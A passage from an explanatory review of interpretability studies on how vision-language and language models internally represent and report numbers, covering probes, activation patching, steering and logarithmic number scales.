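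This is weaker evidence of a sense of number than it seems, because the stones were added up outside the model. Recognising a black stone in one position does not necessarily get harder as other positions fill up. The probe shows that the encoder preserved information about every stone, but it does not show that any part of the model represented the quantity 120. Probes on the language part's layers were also perfect for boards of 50 to 99 stones, but they extended the same method and have the same limit.

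A matching task gives better evidence, because the model had to say whether a board and a list of characters held the same number instead of naming the number. After training on boards with up to 49 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time on boards of 50 to 99, although it could not name any of those numbers. Accuracy began to fall partway through that range and dropped to chance beyond 99, where the lists were also longer than any in training. Since guessing is right half the time, a model would score 70% if it produced the right answer without guessing on 40% of trials and guessed on the rest. The model kept some information about quantity, but probably not an exact count.

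Pang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the stones that the probe detects. They masked one to five of these stones so that the model could not attend to them. When they masked up to four, the model's answer almost always fell by exactly the number masked. When they masked five, it fell by five in about three-quarters of cases. The count therefore depends on individual stones, at least on boards with no more than 49 stones, the only boards in this test.

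Their explanation is that the model learned separate representations of number for pictures and text, with no route from an unfamiliar visual quantity to a familiar number word. As evidence, they report that the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) needed for counting stones and counting characters did not overlap in 73.58% of cases. However, the language part had only four heads, so this is weak evidence of how larger models are organised. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports the opposite for Gemma4-12B, describing in the paper's subtitle "a latent numerical frame shared across modality and operation".

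When the small model was wrong, it mostly answered 49, 5 or 6, or gave no answer. Pang and colleagues interpret these as memorised fallbacks, but 5 and 6 could have another cause. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and on its training boards any answer starting with 5 or higher had only one digit. For 53 stones, it might have correctly written "5" and then stopped. If so, it should often answer 5 for boards of 50 to 59 stones and 6 for 60 to 69, and the link from quantity to number words would be partly intact.

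The researchers repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, with up to 20 black stones on 6-by-6 boards. The model's accuracy dropped sharply after five stones and was close to zero by 15, yet the summed probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probe accuracy stayed above 99% through the first 40 layers of the language model and declined slightly in roughly the last 20.

The same caution about adding up applies here. Qwen3-VL-32B was almost certainly trained on images of more than five objects, so a complete lack of such examples can't explain its failure, though it might explain the small model's. The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which made the Qwen models worse at counting dots in tests by Jia and colleagues.

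### Where strong and weak models diverge

Fu and colleagues looked for the number itself rather than for separate objects. They averaged the patch vectors at each layer and trained a linear probe to read the number of dots from the average. In both strong and weak models, the probe could read the number early in the vision encoder and still could at its end. In the later layers of the language component, the strong models kept this information, while the weak ones lost it rapidly on the way to the output.

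The early signal may reflect total dot area rather than number. The probe images had dots of constant size, so total area rose with the number of dots, and an average over patches can preserve total area. Training a probe on these images and testing it on the set with constant total area would have distinguished the two explanations.

Area cannot easily explain the later divergence, because strong and weak models received the same images. InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B have the same type of vision encoder and the same input size, but the 8B version has a much larger language model. It chose the right number for 77% of images, compared with 16% for the 1B version. This fits Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the gap lies mainly in the language part, although they describe their probe evidence as correlational.

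### Compressed number scales

Language models also represent written numbers in a way that resembles the logarithmic version of the human number sense. Fu and colleagues gave the language part of each model the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100 and recorded the activity at layer 12. They found the direction along which the 100 vectors varied most, noted each number's position s on it, and compared two fits:

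s = a × log(n) + b

s = a × n + b

For the four stronger models, the logarithmic fit explained 95% of the variation on average, compared with 73% for the linear fit. Among the weaker models, InternVL3-1B had a clear logarithmic pattern, LLaVA-1.5 fitted neither scale well, and CLIP was slightly closer to linear.

Cacioli measured the distances between the models' internal activity for different numbers, using 26 values from 1 to 1,000. In both main models, Llama and Mistral, a logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one at all 16 of the later layers. This may be because small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a system with limited capacity does better to represent them more finely. Cacioli confirmed this frequency pattern in web text but did not test the cause by varying the training data.

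Such a scale does not produce Weber's law by itself, because errors depend on the noise in the internal estimates (σ) as well as on the spacing. If σ fell from a human-like 0.14 to 0.02, an observer with the same scale would almost never be wrong when comparing 7 with 8. The numeral 8 produces the same activity in a model every time it appears in the same sentence, so the spacing alone does not make the model confuse it with 7.

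Cacioli's results show that a model's internal scale for quantity does not by itself determine how the model compares quantities. Mistral had the same kind of scale as Llama, but its comparisons did not follow Weber's law. A version of Llama without instruction tuning also had the scale, but it compared quantities no better than chance.

Cacioli also pushed the models' activity along the direction that tracked number, to see whether this changed their comparisons. At layer 5 of Llama, the push moved the answer probabilities by only 2.8 percentage points, but this was about four times the effect of pushes in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the push had little more effect than a random one. Later layers may still use number in a way that a push along one direction cannot reveal.

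Single-unit responses are also easy to misread. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found units tuned to number in all 17 language models it examined. How the researchers selected those units determined whether they peaked at a preferred number or just responded more strongly to larger numbers.

### Changing the activity to change the answer

Che and colleagues used activation patching to trace how Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets from an image to a number word. They made pairs of images with different numbers of dots, such as three and five, but otherwise identical layouts. They saved the model's activations on the five-dot image, then ran it on the three-dot image and replaced the activations of selected tokens at one layer with the saved ones. If the answer changed from three to five, those tokens carried the number at that layer.

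Across 100 pairs, the image tokens had this effect up to about layer 15. Between layers 15 and 22, the influence shifted to the last token of the prompt. The correct number word became the model's top prediction only at layers 27 and 28, the last two. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same shift, but LLaVA-1.5 did not. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* and found that some of the number information is in background regions of the image, so a probe that reads only the objects could miss part of it.

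Patching shows where number information travels in a model, but not why the model answers wrongly. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) studied the errors of four small open models on images of one to nine objects in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They trained one set of probes to read the true count and another to read the model's own answer. The probes could read the true count at earlier layers than the answer, and the two sets relied on largely different directions in the model's activity. The difference in directions is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two probes for the same count would agree, since many directions can give equally good readings.

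The researchers then tested one model, InternVL2-1B, by adding a push to its activity:

new x = x + α × RMS(x) × d

Here α sets the strength of the push, RMS(x) is the typical size of the entries in x, and d points from the probe's weights for the model's answer to its weights for the true count. On the set of images where the push worked best, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Random pushes did not help, and strong pushes made results worse.

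The probe's directions therefore influence the answer. But the researchers used the true count to choose each push, so the improvement does not show that the model already had the count and failed to express it. Even with this information, the net gain was only about a quarter of the model's errors.

A third kind of probe predicted whether an answer was wrong, without access to the true count. When it flagged an error, the researchers told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again, which raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average. The probe contributed little to the largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, because asking again about every image worked just as well. For InternVL2-1B on the same images, asking again about every image lowered accuracy by 3 points, while asking again only about flagged images raised it by 5.3. The probe might still be detecting crowded or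 difficult images rather than a conflict between the true count and the answer.

### A noisy percept or a faulty mapping

A model's answers could fall near the middle of a range because its internal representation of number is noisy and a prior pulls its estimates toward the middle, or because the representation is sound but the model maps it badly to number words. A probe trained to read number from the model's activations can help separate these explanations, because noise in the representation limits the probe's accuracy as well as the model's.

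If the Bayesian observer has a range of 0 to 100 and a prior with a standard deviation of 29, a response slope of 0.5 requires noise with a standard deviation of 29 as well. Even the best possible estimate from the percept then has a typical error of about 20. If a probe can read the number to within two or three from the same activity, the percept is not that noisy, and the flattening must arise later. The probe has to read the total directly, because summing separate detections, as Pang and colleagues did, would miss any noise that enters when the model combines the objects into a quantity.

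Some evidence suggests that number information inside a model gets noisier as the number grows. When Che and colleagues plotted the activity for images of dots in two dimensions, images with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. They also asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained each number of objects from 0 to 100. Its answers were yes for a narrow range of numbers when the image showed a few umbrellas, and for a wider, less stable range when the scene was difficult. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, but the yes-or-no answers also suggest growing uncertainty and don't depend on the plots.

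Models sometimes seem to register the correct number of parts on a familiar object but still answer with the usual number. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) probed two Qwen models on altered pictures made by Vo and colleagues, such as birds with three legs. When a model wrongly gave the usual number, a probe at some middle layer had assigned the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. Later layers then favoured the usual number. A Bayesian observer with such clear evidence should rely very little on the prior, so the models gave the prior too much weight in these cases.

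The repeated answer of 49 on Go boards fits a prior learned in training better than a simple failure to find a number word. An observer who had learned that boards never hold more than 49 stones would also answer 49 for a board that seemed to hold 75. Such a prior pulls answers toward the edge of the training range rather than its middle.

None of these studies probed a model with a clear preference for middle values. Outside researchers can't probe GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its weights, but they could probe Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, two open models from the same squares-and-circles study. If a probe tracked the number of squares with a slope near 1 and little scatter while the model's answers barely changed, the error would come from the mapping between the model's internal representation and its answers.
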